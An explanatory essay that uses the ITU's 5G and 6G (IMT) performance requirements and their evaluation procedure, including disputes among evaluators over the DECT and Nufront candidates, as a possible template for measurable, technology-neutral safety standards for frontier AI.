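# Technology-neutral performance requirements as a template for frontier AI safety standards

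## What is a technology-neutral performance requirement, and why consider one for AI?

A technology-neutral performance requirement is a rule that sets a measurable result and leaves open how to reach it. For example, an authority that wants responsive phone networks could require manufacturers to deliver a small packet of data across the radio link within one millisecond, rather than requiring them to use a particular antenna. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, took this approach for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. The February draft of ITU's *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)* (2017) sets the one-millisecond limit for a nearly empty packet travelling in one direction, with a single user on an otherwise idle network.

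For another target in that draft, a peak download rate of 30 bits per second per hertz of spectrum, ITU's experts did assume a particular antenna arrangement, one that sends eight streams of data at once. But they noted that the assumption "does not form part of the requirement", so a manufacturer that reaches 30 some other way also passes.

Governments might be able to write safety rules for the most capable AI systems in the same way, by stating a required result and a test for it and leaving everything else open. The approach is appealing, but one difficulty is that it is far from obvious what the AI counterpart of a millisecond would be.

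### Four kinds of rule

Regulators have other ways to write a rule, and much of the argument about AI standards is over which to pick. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese, 2019) sorts safety rules into four kinds, based on whether they require an action or a result and whether they target one link in a chain of causes or the final harm.

A design standard prescribes the means, such as a component, a method or an architecture. Coglianese's examples include orders to install a particular type of valve or to build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI example, a rule requiring developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to shape its later behaviour.

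A performance requirement sets a measurable result and lets the regulated party choose how to achieve it. For example, a building owner might have to show that everyone inside can get out within a set time, and could do so with wider stairs, extra doors or better alarms. A requirement for AI could limit how often skilled testers, with fixed time and tools, can get a model to produce instructions for a weapon.

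A process requirement prescribes what an organisation must do (assess, document, report) without fixing the result it must reach. Food safety is the familiar example. Coglianese and Crum (2025) explain in *Leashes, not guardrails* that food plants differ too much for one set of rules, so the law makes each firm identify its own hazards, plan how to control them and keep the plan up to date.

A high-level principle specifies little beyond the final goal. One such principle requires employers to keep a workplace free from recognised hazards. Schuett and colleagues give the example that AI systems "should be safe and secure".

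The boundaries between types of regulation are not sharp in practice. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) gives the example of plants that grow beside railway lines. A regulator can require the railway to keep them from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both rules state a result, but only the second lets an inspector determine compliance with a tape measure. The second rule is also less closely tied to the regulator's aim, since dry brush four feet away can still burn.

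The terminology is also inconsistent. Coglianese found people using "performance-based" for process rules as well, and *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) groups results expressed as metrics with results expressed only as principles. A test on the ITU pattern needs metrics, because an evaluator cannot pass or fail a system on a principle alone.

### Technology neutrality and its price

Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, distinguish three meanings of technology neutrality. It can mean that the same legal principles cover every kind of network, whether copper, cable or mobile. It can mean that regulators do not steer a market towards the structure they prefer. It can also mean that a technical standard describes the result and lets companies choose the technology. The third meaning is the relevant one for performance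 requirements, which apply equally to every design that could achieve the result.

The usual case for neutrality begins with regulators' limited knowledge. A design standard fixes their choice of technology at one moment, and that choice may soon be out of date. It also shuts out rival technologies that might do the job better or more cheaply, and Maxwell and Bourreau add that it favours companies with the resources to lobby for a particular solution. A performance requirement lets newcomers with unusual designs compete, and it can outlast the designs officials knew about when they wrote it. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, US presidential orders since the early 1990s have directed federal agencies to specify performance objectives whenever feasible, and the White House budget office cited flexibility and lower cost as reasons.

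By contrast, European authorities imposed a specific technology in the 1990s, the GSM standard for mobile telephony, to build a common market in handsets and compatible services. Maxwell and Bourreau do not judge whether voluntary standards would have worked better, but they argue that imposing a standard becomes riskier as technology changes faster, because the regulator is more likely to choose the wrong design.

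This case is mostly theoretical. Coglianese and colleagues reported on a workshop of regulators and researchers, several of whom thought performance standards preferable in most situations but conceded that little empirical evidence supported them. Seventeen years later, Coglianese still saw a shortage of systematic evidence. A performance requirement can also be less neutral than it looks. Coglianese points out that if only one technology can currently meet a target, a rule about results gives no more freedom than a rule about means. The 30-bit target was derived from an eight-stream antenna, so an engineer with a very different design may reasonably question how open the competition is.

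A performance requirement also depends on someone being able to measure the result. An inspector can see whether a factory has the right valve, but checking what the factory achieves takes instruments, expertise and money, and how much depends on the hazard. A continuous monitor in a smokestack records what comes out. Meltdowns are too rare for anyone to measure a nuclear plant's meltdown rate that way, so regulators rely on computer models that predict it. One participant in the 2002 workshop worried that companies would interpret such models in their own favour, and called this "legitimate self-delusion". Coglianese and colleagues suggest that a design standard may be the better choice where the danger is high and an existing technology works well. For AI, however, Schuett and colleagues take it as a premise that many safety practices are still nascent, which leaves regulators few trusted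 methods to prescribe.

### Mobile generations and the AI frontier

The one-millisecond rule comes from International Mobile Telecommunications (IMT), a process that ITU's radio sector, ITU-R, has run for each recent generation of mobile telephony. Its products share the name: IMT-2000 is 3G, IMT-Advanced is 4G, IMT-2020 is 5G and IMT-2030 will be 6G. ITU-R agrees minimum requirements, companies and industry associations submit designs, and evaluators compare the designs with the requirements. In the current 6G round, an ITU-R expert group settled a draft of 20 requirements in February 2026, according to ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026), and ITU scheduled formal approval for a meeting on 1 December. TelecomTV's *Defining 6G Networks* puts the submission of designs in early 2027.

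Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the successors of the models that first powered chatbots such as ChatGPT. A single model can write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry, which is why governments worry about misuse as well as accidents. Definitions vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in October 2023, noted that "frontier" can mean either models that push past what AI can currently do or models above some fixed level of danger. A model that rivals have overtaken would still count under the second meaning but not the first.

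A generation of mobile technology lasts about a decade, and its requirements can stay fixed for that long, but the AI frontier advances with nearly every major release.

### Why the idea appeals for AI

AI developers replace their leading models within months, often changing how they train or run them, so a rule that names a technique becomes outdated just as quickly. For example, a law requiring reinforcement learning from human feedback would bind developers to that method even after a better one had appeared. Developers could also comply with the law and still produce a dangerous model.

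Rules based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, have a related weakness because compute is an input. Toner and Fist explain that officials like these rules because compute is fairly easy to define and verify and tracks capability closely for a given type of model, and because a high threshold exempts small developers. But new methods may need less compute or use it differently, and once heavy duties depend on the figure, developers have a reason to count in ways that keep it low. Toner and Fist compare this to the US rule that makes financial institutions report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. Even an accurate compute figure can only identify which models need scrutiny, not show that a model is safe.

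High-level principles stay relevant longer than specific rules, though Schuett and colleagues note that they leave developers less certain of their duties and cost regulators more to enforce. Specific rules are clearer and cheaper to enforce, but they date sooner and encourage box-ticking. A performance requirement seems to offer some of the advantages of both, because it is definite enough to check but doesn't prescribe a technique. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended in 2024 that AI regulation "regulate outcomes where possible" because technology-specific approaches date quickly. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, cites that advice and puts substantive performance requirements first among five components that AI standards should have, but expects the requirements to differ by industry.

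Coglianese and Crum think regulators should rely mainly on process requirements for AI, because it has too many uses and changes too fast for uniform performance tests. In support, they can cite studies that found fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning became mandatory. But they allow exceptions. They think an AI-assisted braking system should pass the same test as any other brakes, and that a regulator might require a chatbot to answer a request about self-harm with details of a crisis line. These exceptions matter because a safety standard for frontier AI would need tests only for a few specified dangers, not for everything a model does. It remains disputed whether those dangers can be separated from the rest of a general-purpose model's behaviour as easily as braking can be separated from the rest of a car. Coglianese and Crum expect that to be much harder.

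### Three separate questions

Debates about AI standards often run together three questions that can have different answers for the same safety property.

Stating the property as a number means deciding how much failure to accept. The 5G draft required a 99.999% probability that a small packet would arrive within a millisecond. Yoo uses the same figure for AI, noting that a model that is right 99.999% of the time errs on average once in every hundred thousand attempts. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, that is ten thousand errors daily. Ten thousand sets of usable weapon instructions would be far more serious than ten thousand lost packets, and engineers cannot decide on their own how many failures are acceptable. The Productivity Commission suggests comparing an AI system with what would happen without it, such as a self-driving car with a competent human driver, which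 helps wherever such a baseline exists.

An outsider must be able to measure the property that a performance requirement covers. Even a well-defined property can fail this test, for example if measuring it requires records that only the developer can see. Coglianese and Crum doubt that regulators will often be able to measure the outputs of concern, which they write may be "practically impossible for any outside regulator to monitor".

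An AI model that passes a test may still be unsafe in use. Even for mobile networks, ITU states that its 6G requirements do not "guarantee real-world deployment performance". That gap is tolerable for a network, since falling short of its test figures mostly disappoints customers. Yoo observes that any test covers a finite number of scenarios, while new ones keep arising in the real world, and describes how a standard for automated driving from the engineering body IEEE deals with this problem. The standard lists twenty-three attributes that an inspector can verify and, separately, six that only real-world validation can demonstrate. Attributes of the second kind are a problem for frontier models, because collecting the evidence means releasing the model first.

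## How does the IMT process turn a goal into a pass or a fail?

ITU-R first stated its goals for 5G in general terms. ITU's *The outcome of the evaluation, consensus building and decision* (2020) still describes the desired capabilities as including a "very high peak data rate", "quite low air interface latency" and "enhanced security and privacy". These phrases set no threshold that a design could fail to meet, but ITU-R also had a list of minimum values. By July 2020, when the report came out, ITU-R had checked seven candidates against that list, accepted five and sent two back for further evaluation.

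To turn a goal into a pass or a fail, the IMT experts had to replace its adjectives with quantities that an outsider could check. They didn't do this for every goal. None of the thirteen technical requirements they wrote for 5G covers security or privacy. For the goals they did quantify, they also needed a test method and a procedure that set out who would run the test and who would decide the result.

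### Three reports

ITU-R divided the 5G rules among three reports, and ITU approved all of them on 20 November 2017. Report M.2410 contains the requirements, with a definition and a minimum value for nearly every one. Report M.2412 contains the instructions for measuring them. Report M.2411 is in effect the application form.

M.2410 and M.2412 make sense only together. For example, M.2410 requires a network to serve a million devices per square kilometre at "a specific quality of service". M.2412 defines that quality by fixing the size of the message each device sends, the time allowed for delivery and the share of messages that must arrive. With tiny messages and a generous deadline, a million devices might be easy to serve, so the difficulty of the requirement depends in large part on the test method. The same would be true for AI, where a limit of "no more than one harmful answer in 10,000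 attempts" would mean little until someone specified the attempts.

ITU-R lets proponents choose their technology, but evaluators must know the design in detail to simulate it. ITU's *Requirements, evaluation criteria and submission templates for the development of IMT-2020* (2017) therefore requires proponents to describe how their design puts data onto radio waves, corrects errors, and hands a moving phone from one base station to the next. They must even give the antenna tilt angle used in their own calculations. The template states that listing an item "shall not imply that it is a minimum requirement".

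M.2411 also sets a few yes-or-no conditions. A candidate must support a range of services, work in at least one frequency band that governments have identified for IMT, and be able to use frequencies above 24.25 GHz.

### The requirements and their values

ITU-R wrote the 5G requirements around three usage scenarios. Enhanced mobile broadband covers phones and laptops, massive machine-type communications covers very large numbers of simple devices such as sensors, and ultra-reliable and low-latency communications covers uses in which a late or lost message matters a great deal. The table shortens these names to broadband, machine-type and low-latency. "Down" means from the network to the user, and "up" means the reverse. The values come from the February 2017 draft of M.2410, and ITU-R used the same figures to assess candidates in 2020.

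| Requirement | Minimum | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak data rate | 20 Gbit/s down, 10 Gbit/s up | Broadband |
| Peak spectral efficiency | 30 bit/s/Hz down, 15 bit/s/Hz up | Broadband |
| User experienced data rate (5th percentile) | 100 Mbit/s down, 50 Mbit/s up | Broadband, dense urban |
| 5th percentile user spectral efficiency, down | 0.3 bit/s/Hz indoors, 0.225 dense urban, 0.12 rural | Broadband |
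| Average spectral efficiency per transmission point, down | 9 bit/s/Hz indoors, 7.8 dense urban, 3.3 rural | Broadband |
| Area traffic capacity | 10 Mbit/s per square metre, down | Broadband, indoors |
| Latency for user data | 4 ms for broadband, 1 ms for low-latency | Broadband, low-latency |
| Latency for waking from a battery-saving state | 20 ms | Broadband, low-latency |
| Connection density | 1,000,000 devices per square kilometre | Machine-type |
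| Energy efficiency | Support for a high sleep ratio and long sleep duration (no figure) | Broadband |
| Reliability | 99.999% chance of delivering a 32-byte packet within 1 ms at the edge of coverage | Low-latency |
| Mobility, up | From 1.5 bit/s/Hz at 10 km/h indoors to 0.45 bit/s/Hz at 500 km/h in rural areas | Broadband |
| Interruption when moving between base stations | 0 ms | Broadband, low-latency |
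| Bandwidth | At least 100 MHz, and up to 1 GHz in higher bands | General |

The table has fourteen rows because it separates the two latencies, which ITU puts under one heading.

Each short label has a definition that an engineer can compute. For example, two kinds of spectral efficiency describe a busy network. To find the average, the evaluator adds up all the bits that users correctly receive and divides the total by the time, the bandwidth and the number of transmission points. To find the 5th percentile, the evaluator calculates each user's own rate per hertz, ranks the users from slowest to fastest and takes the value 5% of the way up, which about 95% of users match or exceed.

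Suppose a transmission point in a dense city has 100 MHz of spectrum. To meet the average requirement, it must deliver 780 megabits per second across all its users (7.8 × 100 MHz). The user at the 5th percentile must also get at least 22.5 megabits per second (0.225 × 100 MHz). A design could raise its average by giving nearly all its capacity to users close to the mast, but it would fail the 5th-percentile requirement. The same pairing of an average with a minimum for the worst-served users could be used for any AI property where a good average might hide a few terrible cases.

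### A worked example: 20 gigabits per second

The peak data rate shows how the numbers fit together. ITU-R defines it as the fastest rate a single device could receive with no errors and every available radio resource devoted to it. The formula in the draft is short:

peak data rate = bandwidth × peak spectral efficiency

A design that achieves exactly the required 30 bit/s/Hz needs about 667 MHz of spectrum (20 ÷ 30 = 0.667 GHz) to reach the peak rate of 20 Gbit/s. The bandwidth requirement is only 100 MHz, which gives 3 Gbit/s at the same efficiency. A candidate that barely met the bandwidth and efficiency minimums would therefore fall far short of the required peak rate.

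A design can close the gap by combining spectrum from several bands or by using spectrum more efficiently. The evaluator calculates a rate for each band and adds the results, so seven 100 MHz channels at 30 bit/s/Hz would give 21 Gbit/s. At 40 bit/s/Hz, a design would need only 500 MHz to reach 20 Gbit/s. However, a proponent can't make up for poor efficiency with more spectrum. A design that uses 1 GHz at 20 bit/s/Hz reaches 20 Gbit/s but still fails, because its efficiency is below the separate minimum of 30 bit/s/Hz.

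Other headline figures also come from multiplying bandwidth by spectral efficiency. In the simplest case, with one frequency band and one layer of transmission points, the user experienced data rate is the bandwidth times the 5th percentile efficiency. A dense-urban network at exactly 0.225 bit/s/Hz needs about 444 MHz to give users at the 5th percentile 100 Mbit/s. Area traffic capacity is the bandwidth times the average efficiency times the number of transmission points per square metre. With one point for every 500 square metres of floor and an average of 9 bit/s/Hz, an indoor network needs about 556 MHz to reach 10 Mbit/s per square metre, or half that bandwidth with twice as many points.

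The thirteen requirements are therefore less independent than they look in a list. Several of the most quotable ones depend on the design's efficiency and also on how much spectrum an operator holds and how many masts it puts up, which the design doesn't determine. The user data rate requirement doesn't include the bandwidths that ITU-R's experts had in mind, just as the 30-bit target doesn't include the antenna it was based on.

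### Inspection, analysis and simulation

A candidate is a specification on paper, so nobody has to build a phone that downloads at 20 Gbit/s. Evaluators have three ways of checking the specification. Lee describes them for the 6G round in *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization*, and the 5G round used the same three. Lee is a Samsung engineer who chairs the ITU-R group that coordinates the 6G process.

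Inspection means reading the proposal to see whether it has a given function or parameter. This is enough for bandwidth, where the evaluator only needs to check whether the design supports 100 MHz. Analysis means calculation, as with the peak rate above. An evaluator can also calculate latency by adding up the delays a packet encounters crossing the radio link.

Evaluators use simulation for results that depend on many things at once. A link-level simulation models one radio connection, with its noise and fading. A system-level simulation models a whole network, with users scattered across many cells and interfering with one another. An evaluator can't use a formula to find the slowest 5% of users in a city, because the answer depends on where all the users are and what they are doing. Reliability and connection density also need simulation.

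Inspection leaves the least room for dispute. Simulation leaves the most, because two competent teams can write different software for the same scenario, and ITU-R tries to limit this by fixing the conditions. It calls each fixed set a test environment, which combines a usage scenario with a type of place. Ericsson (2017) presented the 5G environments to a workshop as a grid of three scenarios and four places. Twelve combinations were possible and ITU-R chose five:

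- broadband in an indoor hotspot
- broadband in a dense urban area
- broadband in a rural area
- machine-type communications across a wider urban area
- low-latency communications across a wider urban area

The requirements vary by environment. Indoors, where users sit still or walk, the required average efficiency is about three times as high as in the rural environment. But a rural network has to keep working for someone on a train at 500 km/h.

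Evaluation groups may add their own methods if the official ones don't suit a new design, provided they share them with the other groups and with ITU. A January 2025 working draft of the 6G evaluation guidelines, posted online by IAFI, an Indian telecoms foundation, leaves "a degree of freedom to encompass new technologies". The draft doesn't cover the selection of candidates, which is a separate step from evaluation in the IMT process.

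### Nine steps, from invitation to specification

ITU-R's *Submission, evaluation process and consensus building for IMT-2020* (2019) sets out the nine-step procedure that connects those jobs. Working Party 5D, the ITU-R expert group responsible for IMT, does most of the central work.

Step 1 is the invitation. On 22 March 2016 ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, the secretariat of ITU-R, sent out a circular letter calling for designs and for groups willing to evaluate them. The three reports were still twenty months from approval, so companies began work while ITU-R was still deciding the requirements. Addenda to the letter supplied the details as they became available.

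Step 2 is development, which usually happens outside ITU. Proponents could submit either a single radio interface technology (RIT) or several complementary ones, which ITU calls a "set of RITs". The threshold for entry was lower than for passing. To enter, a single technology had to meet the minimum requirements in at least three of the five test environments, including two for broadband. In a set, each technology had to meet the requirements in at least two environments, and the set as a whole had to meet them in at least four, covering all three usage scenarios.

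Step 3, submission, ran from October 2017 to July 2019 and was open to governments, to companies and other bodies that belong to ITU-R, and under certain rules to outside organisations. Each submission had to include the completed templates and an evaluation of the design against the official criteria. Proponents could do this evaluation themselves or endorse someone else's, but ITU-R treated a submission without one as incomplete. Each proposal also had to name the version of the requirements it was aiming at, which could be any version still in force. This protects developers from changes to the requirements after design work has started.

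The Bureau acknowledged receipt, and ITU-R accepted seven submissions as complete. That meant only that the paperwork was all there.

Evaluation groups carry out step 4. ITU-R members, standards organisations and others could register as evaluators, preferably before the end of 2017, and had until February 2020 to deliver their reports. Thirteen groups delivered reports. ITU-R urged the groups to exchange information as they worked, partly so that ITU-R could understand why their results differed. It posts the reports on its website. In step 5, which overlaps with the evaluations, Working Party 5D coordinates the groups and answers requests for guidance.

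In step 6, Working Party 5D reads the evaluation groups' reports alongside the proponents' own evaluations and decides whether each candidate passes. Three environments were enough earlier in the process, but a candidate must now meet the minimum requirements in all five. Each part of a combined submission must still meet them in at least two. Results aren't averaged, so excellent latency can't offset a shortfall in rural coverage.

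A proponent that fails step 6 may return to earlier steps to revise or clarify the design, or to partner with another proponent. This is why the entry threshold is low. A technology that does only part of the job well can enter early, and its proponent can then improve it or find partners before the stricter test.

Step 7 is a decision by consensus. ITU-R wants a small number of technologies with broad industry support, so it encourages proponents to merge similar designs. In the 5G round, it found that submissions from China and South Korea were technically identical to work by the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), through which seven regional standards bodies write most of the world's mobile specifications. Grouping the duplicates reduced the five accepted submissions to three technologies. The Step 7 decision was scheduled for June 2020.

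In step 8, Working Party 5D turns the accepted designs into an ITU Recommendation, M.2150, which was due for completion in November 2020. Step 9 covers the work that follows outside ITU, including equipment design, field trials, roaming agreements, network construction and, where a country requires it, official approval of equipment. The schedule allowed 56 months from the invitation to the completion of the specification.

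### What a proponent gains

Once accepted, a design becomes one of the official IMT-2020 technologies in M.2150. ITU-R wants M.2150 to be detailed enough for equipment from different makers to work together anywhere in the world, including when users roam abroad, which would give manufacturers a global market.

The other attraction of the IMT name is spectrum. M.2411 lists twelve frequency ranges, from 450 MHz to 4,990 MHz, that the Radio Regulations identify for IMT. National authorities "would endeavour to make spectrum available" from them. The wording is tentative because governments, not ITU, issue licences, but a technology with the IMT name fits bands that they have already earmarked.

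ITU Recommendations are voluntary, and a proponent whose candidate fails goes without the recognition but pays no fine. Success does not certify any particular phone or base station, because ITU-R has approved only the specification. Both points limit the comparison with AI. A safety standard for AI may need to keep dangerous systems from reaching the public as well as reward good ones, and people will use the trained model itself, which may not match its specification.

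The specification also keeps changing after approval. ITU last approved a version of M.2150 on 19 February 2026, but it last approved the requirements in M.2410 in November 2017. Engineers have kept revising the 5G technologies for years while the targets stayed the same, as a technology-neutral rule is supposed to allow.

### Earlier rounds

ITU-R used this process before 5G. Slides from techUK, a British trade association, call 6G "the fourth round" and name the main technologies that earlier rounds recognised. IMT-2000, the 3G round, produced WCDMA, its faster successor HSPA and "others" rather than a single world standard.

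IMT-Advanced, the 4G round, recognised 3GPP's LTE-Advanced and IEEE's 802.16m. Its procedure was already close to that of the later round. Under ITU's *Submission and evaluation process and consensus building*, proponents could submit a single technology or a set of them at any time after the circular letter, up to seven days before a Working Party 5D meeting in late 2009. The process included evaluation and consensus-building from the start, and the round had its own report on technical performance, M.2134. The content of the requirements changed most from one generation to the next.

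### The 6G round

The current round began in October 2024, when ITU-R issued the invitation for IMT-2030, again before the rules were complete. The nine steps are the same, but ITU's *Submission, evaluation process and consensus building for IMT-2030* (2024) left the number of test environments a candidate must pass to a later revision.

Working Party 5D produced draft evaluation guidelines in June 2026, after its draft requirements, and finished the submission templates and a revised process document in October. Its parent body, Study Group 5, was due to consider all four texts in December. They count as drafts until ITU publishes approved versions, and in the meantime only ITU members can read *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2030 radio interface(s)* (2026).

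ITU counts seven of the 20 requirements as new, while Lee counts six, covering positioning accuracy, sensing, AI, "resilience and extended connectivity", link distance and a group of composite requirements. The counts probably differ because of how each source treats latency. ITU's 5G draft puts both latencies under one heading and so has 13 requirements, which leaves seven of the 20 as new. Lee lists the latencies separately and gets 14, which leaves six.

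Some of the additions take IMT beyond communication. One is sensing, which uses the network's radio signals to locate objects that carry no device, much as radar does. Of the seven test environments, two are for sensing and positioning, one in a factory hall and one in a city. Three are for "immersive communication", the successor to mobile broadband. The remaining two are for large numbers of connected machines and for very reliable, fast links inside factories.

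The October draft also supplies the missing number of test environments a candidate must pass. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Oct 2026* (2026), a post on an engineering society's technology blog, a single technology must meet the requirements in at least six of the seven environments. The draft makes five of them compulsory, so a single technology may skip one of the two sensing environments. A combined submission must cover all seven, and each of its parts must cover at least four. Every candidate must also meet the requirements for either wide-area connectivity or AI-related services, two usage scenarios that have no test environment of their own. These criteria apply at step 2, where the 5G round required only three environments out of five.

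Other goals still don't affect whether a candidate passes, as was the case with security in 5G. The October draft treats sustainability and security as design principles, and proponents "are encouraged to describe" how their candidates reflect them.

Submissions open in February 2027. On the 10th of that month Working Party 5D plans a workshop in Geneva where, according to ITU (2026), its experts will explain the rules before potential proponents and evaluation groups present their plans. Evaluators have been able to register since June 2026, well before there is anything to evaluate. The remaining dates are:

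| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| February 2029 | Deadline for submissions |
| October 2029 | Deadline for evaluation reports |
| February 2030 | Decision on which technologies to accept |
| June 2030 | Completion of the specification |

Even this schedule is tight for proponents. IEEE ComSoc notes that 3GPP plans to freeze the last part of its first 6G specifications, the machine-readable message definitions, in March 2029, a month after ITU's deadline. A proponent that submits on the final day will wait about a year for a decision.

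## How independent were the IMT evaluators, and what happened when they disagreed?

Fifteen organisations registered to evaluate the 5G candidates. One withdrew and another never reported, so ITU-R had thirteen sets of findings in 2020. ITU officially calls these organisations Independent Evaluation Groups, but its invitation to register included no test of independence.

The groups agreed that 3GPP's designs passed. They disagreed about two less familiar candidates, a successor to the DECT cordless-phone standard and a system from the Chinese company Nufront. ITU-R accepted the DECT successor in 2021, after a second evaluation, and was still rejecting versions of Nufront's system in 2025.

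### Who the evaluators were

Several groups came from industry associations or standards bodies, including the 5G Infrastructure Association in Europe, the 5G India Forum, Japan's Fifth Generation Mobile Communications Promotion Forum (5GMF), ATIS in the United States and TTA in South Korea. Canada, China, Africa and the Pacific had national or regional groups. Others were closer to research, such as the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology (BNRist) and the Wireless World Research Forum.

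People who can simulate a mobile network often work for companies that build or run one, and some of the groups named industry contacts in their paperwork. The technical contacts on 5GMF's 2020 report about Nufront were engineers at Fujitsu and NEC. The contact for the 5G India Forum in 2021 was a deputy director general of COAI, the association of India's mobile operators.

ITU's records also show direct ties between evaluators and a proponent. ITU names seven standards bodies that put forward specifications on behalf of 3GPP, and two of them, ATIS and TTA, also ran evaluation groups. Both groups assessed and passed 3GPP's single-technology submission. Japan's ARIB is another of the seven, and 5GMF's secretary general had an ARIB email address.

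These ties probably didn't decide the outcome. The same records show no such tie for the Canadian group, which also found that 3GPP's design met every requirement. But 3GPP's membership is so broad that it may be hard to find a group with the right expertise and no connection to it.

### What the evaluators took from the proponents

Evaluators depend on a proponent for the facts about its candidate's design. According to a report that ITU posted, the Wireless World Research Forum simulated Nufront's design using the settings for each radio link from Nufront's specification, which it checked against Nufront's self-evaluation. This is a sensible way to make sure the simulation matches the design.

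Some groups relied on the proponent for results as well as settings. Africa Evaluation Group's *Nufront RITs evaluation using analytical method* (2020) summarises results the group received from Nufront. The group still answered no on area traffic capacity and on both latency limits for user data, so using a proponent's results did not always mean accepting its conclusions.

ITU-R encouraged contact between evaluators and proponents. It opened an online discussion area for them in July 2018. In December 2019 it held a workshop in Geneva, attended by about 100 people (ITU, *Agreed ‘Way Forward’ Option 2*, 2020). Proponents presented their technologies and self-evaluations in the morning, and ten evaluation groups presented their methods and interim findings in the afternoon.

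At the July 2019 deadline, Working Party 5D found that DECT's and Nufront's self-evaluations were incomplete. It gave both proponents, along with India's standards body TSDSI, until 10 September to supply what was missing, and called this a one-time exception. By December it considered all three submissions complete. Some participants still saw possible contradictions between Nufront's specification and its self-evaluation, and the meeting did not resolve them.

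### Ten reports for one candidate, two for another

The seven submissions received very different amounts of scrutiny. The counts below are those in ITU's 2020 outcome report.

| Submission | Evaluation reports | Decision in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP, single technology | 10 | Accepted |
| 3GPP, combined | 7 | Accepted |
| China | Used the 3GPP results | Accepted |
| South Korea | Used the 3GPP results | Accepted |
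| TSDSI (India) | 2 | Accepted |
| DECT | 6, of which 4 covered the new technology | Sent back for further evaluation |
| Nufront | 8 | Sent back for further evaluation |

The duplicate submissions from China and South Korea needed no separate evaluations. South Korea's matched 3GPP's single-technology submission. China's contained the same technology plus a part designed for simple connected devices, taken from 3GPP's combined submission.

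A report need not cover every requirement, so the number of reports can mislead. For example, the 5G Infrastructure Association's *Final Evaluation Report* (2020) on Nufront offers only "a subset of the detailed analysis". ITU compiled an item-by-item table showing which questions each group answered. For 3GPP's single technology, nine of the ten groups that submitted reports answered yes on every requirement, and the column for the tenth, the Africa Evaluation Group, is empty.

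The same table shows little outside evidence for TSDSI's candidate. Only one outside group, India's Telecom Centres of Excellence, checked every item, and it answered yes to all of them. The 5G Infrastructure Association and the Africa group each answered yes on the same five items, all concerning spectral efficiency in dense urban or rural areas, and left the rest blank. ITU's outcome report puts the number of relevant evaluations at two, while slides by the chairman of Working Party 5D put it at three.

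ITU-R nevertheless concluded that the evaluations had confirmed TSDSI's design in all five test environments. Nobody had reported a failure, and the chairman's slides record "no question" about whether it passed. The design may well have deserved to pass, but one full evaluation is much weaker evidence than nine, and the official result is a pass in either case.

### DECT-2020: from three failures to acceptance

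DECT is best known as the technology in cordless home phones. In 2019 a committee of ETSI, the European telecoms standards institute, joined with an industry group called the DECT Forum to submit a candidate with two components. One was technically identical to 3GPP's single technology. The other, DECT-2020 NR, was new and covered only two of the five test environments, the machine-type and low-latency ones. Each component had to pass in at least two environments, so DECT-2020 NR had to pass in both.

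Four groups evaluated the new component in 2020. Three of them, the 5G Infrastructure Association, the Chinese Evaluation Group and the 5G India Forum, concluded that it failed the low-latency environment. All three found that it did not meet the 99.999% reliability requirement. The 5G India Forum gave its view orally at the February 2020 meeting and supplied its final written report at the next one.

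The Canadian group thought that DECT-2020 NR did meet the reliability requirement, but couldn't determine whether it supported a million devices per square kilometre. So only the proponent's self-evaluation found that DECT-2020 NR passed in both environments.

Working Party 5D discussed the dispute in June and July 2020 without resolving it. Its chairman, Stephen Blust, argued that ITU-R must have no doubt that a technology meets the requirements, because the resolution governing the process obliges ITU-R to "ensure" that it does. By that standard, neither DECT nor Nufront could go forward.

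Ordinarily, the proponents would have had to apply again in the next open call and start from step 1, which might have delayed a decision until 2023 or 2024. Blust's slides state that the submission and evaluation steps "will not be reopened", but they also offer an exception that would let both candidates return to step 4, with a decision in 2021. The meeting chose the exception. Some governments preferred the ordinary route but said they could accept the compromise, and several speakers insisted that it set no precedent. The same two proponents had already received a one-time exception about a year earlier.

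ITU-R froze both specifications at the versions before that meeting, so the proponents could not repair their designs, but evaluators could consider new analysis and supporting material. There was a reasonable case for a second look because the DECT submission, as the Wireless World Research Forum (WWRF) later noted, "did not receive a complete evaluation" the first time.

Six groups took part in the second evaluation. Their verdicts on DECT-2020 NR appear in ITU's *The outcome of ‘Way Forward’ Option 2* (2021):

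- Three groups found that it met the requirements in both environments.
- Two found that it passed the machine-type environment but could not reach a conclusion on the low-latency one.
- One gave no conclusion on either.

ITU-R accepted the candidate. Half of the evaluators had passed it outright, and the other half had not reached a conclusion on the environment that caused the original dispute.

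The evaluators had also changed. Of the groups evaluating DECT-2020 NR this time, only the Canadian group and the 5G India Forum had also assessed it in 2020. Two of the three groups that had failed it, the 5G Infrastructure Association and the Chinese Evaluation Group, did not take part again. The third, the 5G India Forum, did, but it must not have failed the technology again, since none of the six verdicts was a failure.

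One of the new evaluators was a group within ETSI, whose DECT committee was a proponent. The group belonged to a different ETSI committee, TC MSG, according to ITU's *Evaluation Report received from ETSI Evaluation Group* (2021). This institutional tie is documented, but it doesn't show that the DECT committee influenced the evaluation.

ITU's outcome report gives only the total for each verdict, so readers cannot tell whether ETSI's group passed DECT-2020 NR or reached no firm conclusion. Even if ETSI's group was one of the three that passed it in both environments, two other groups did too. But the report should still say which group reached which verdict, because when a candidate passes with three clear endorsements, it matters whether one of them came from the proponent's own organisation.

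### Nufront: one yes against many noes

Eight groups reported on Nufront's system, EUHT, in 2020. Five found that it failed in both the broadband and the low-latency environments, and the Wireless World Research Forum found that it failed in the low-latency one. The Canadian group's findings were inconclusive. Only BNRist found that EUHT met every requirement.

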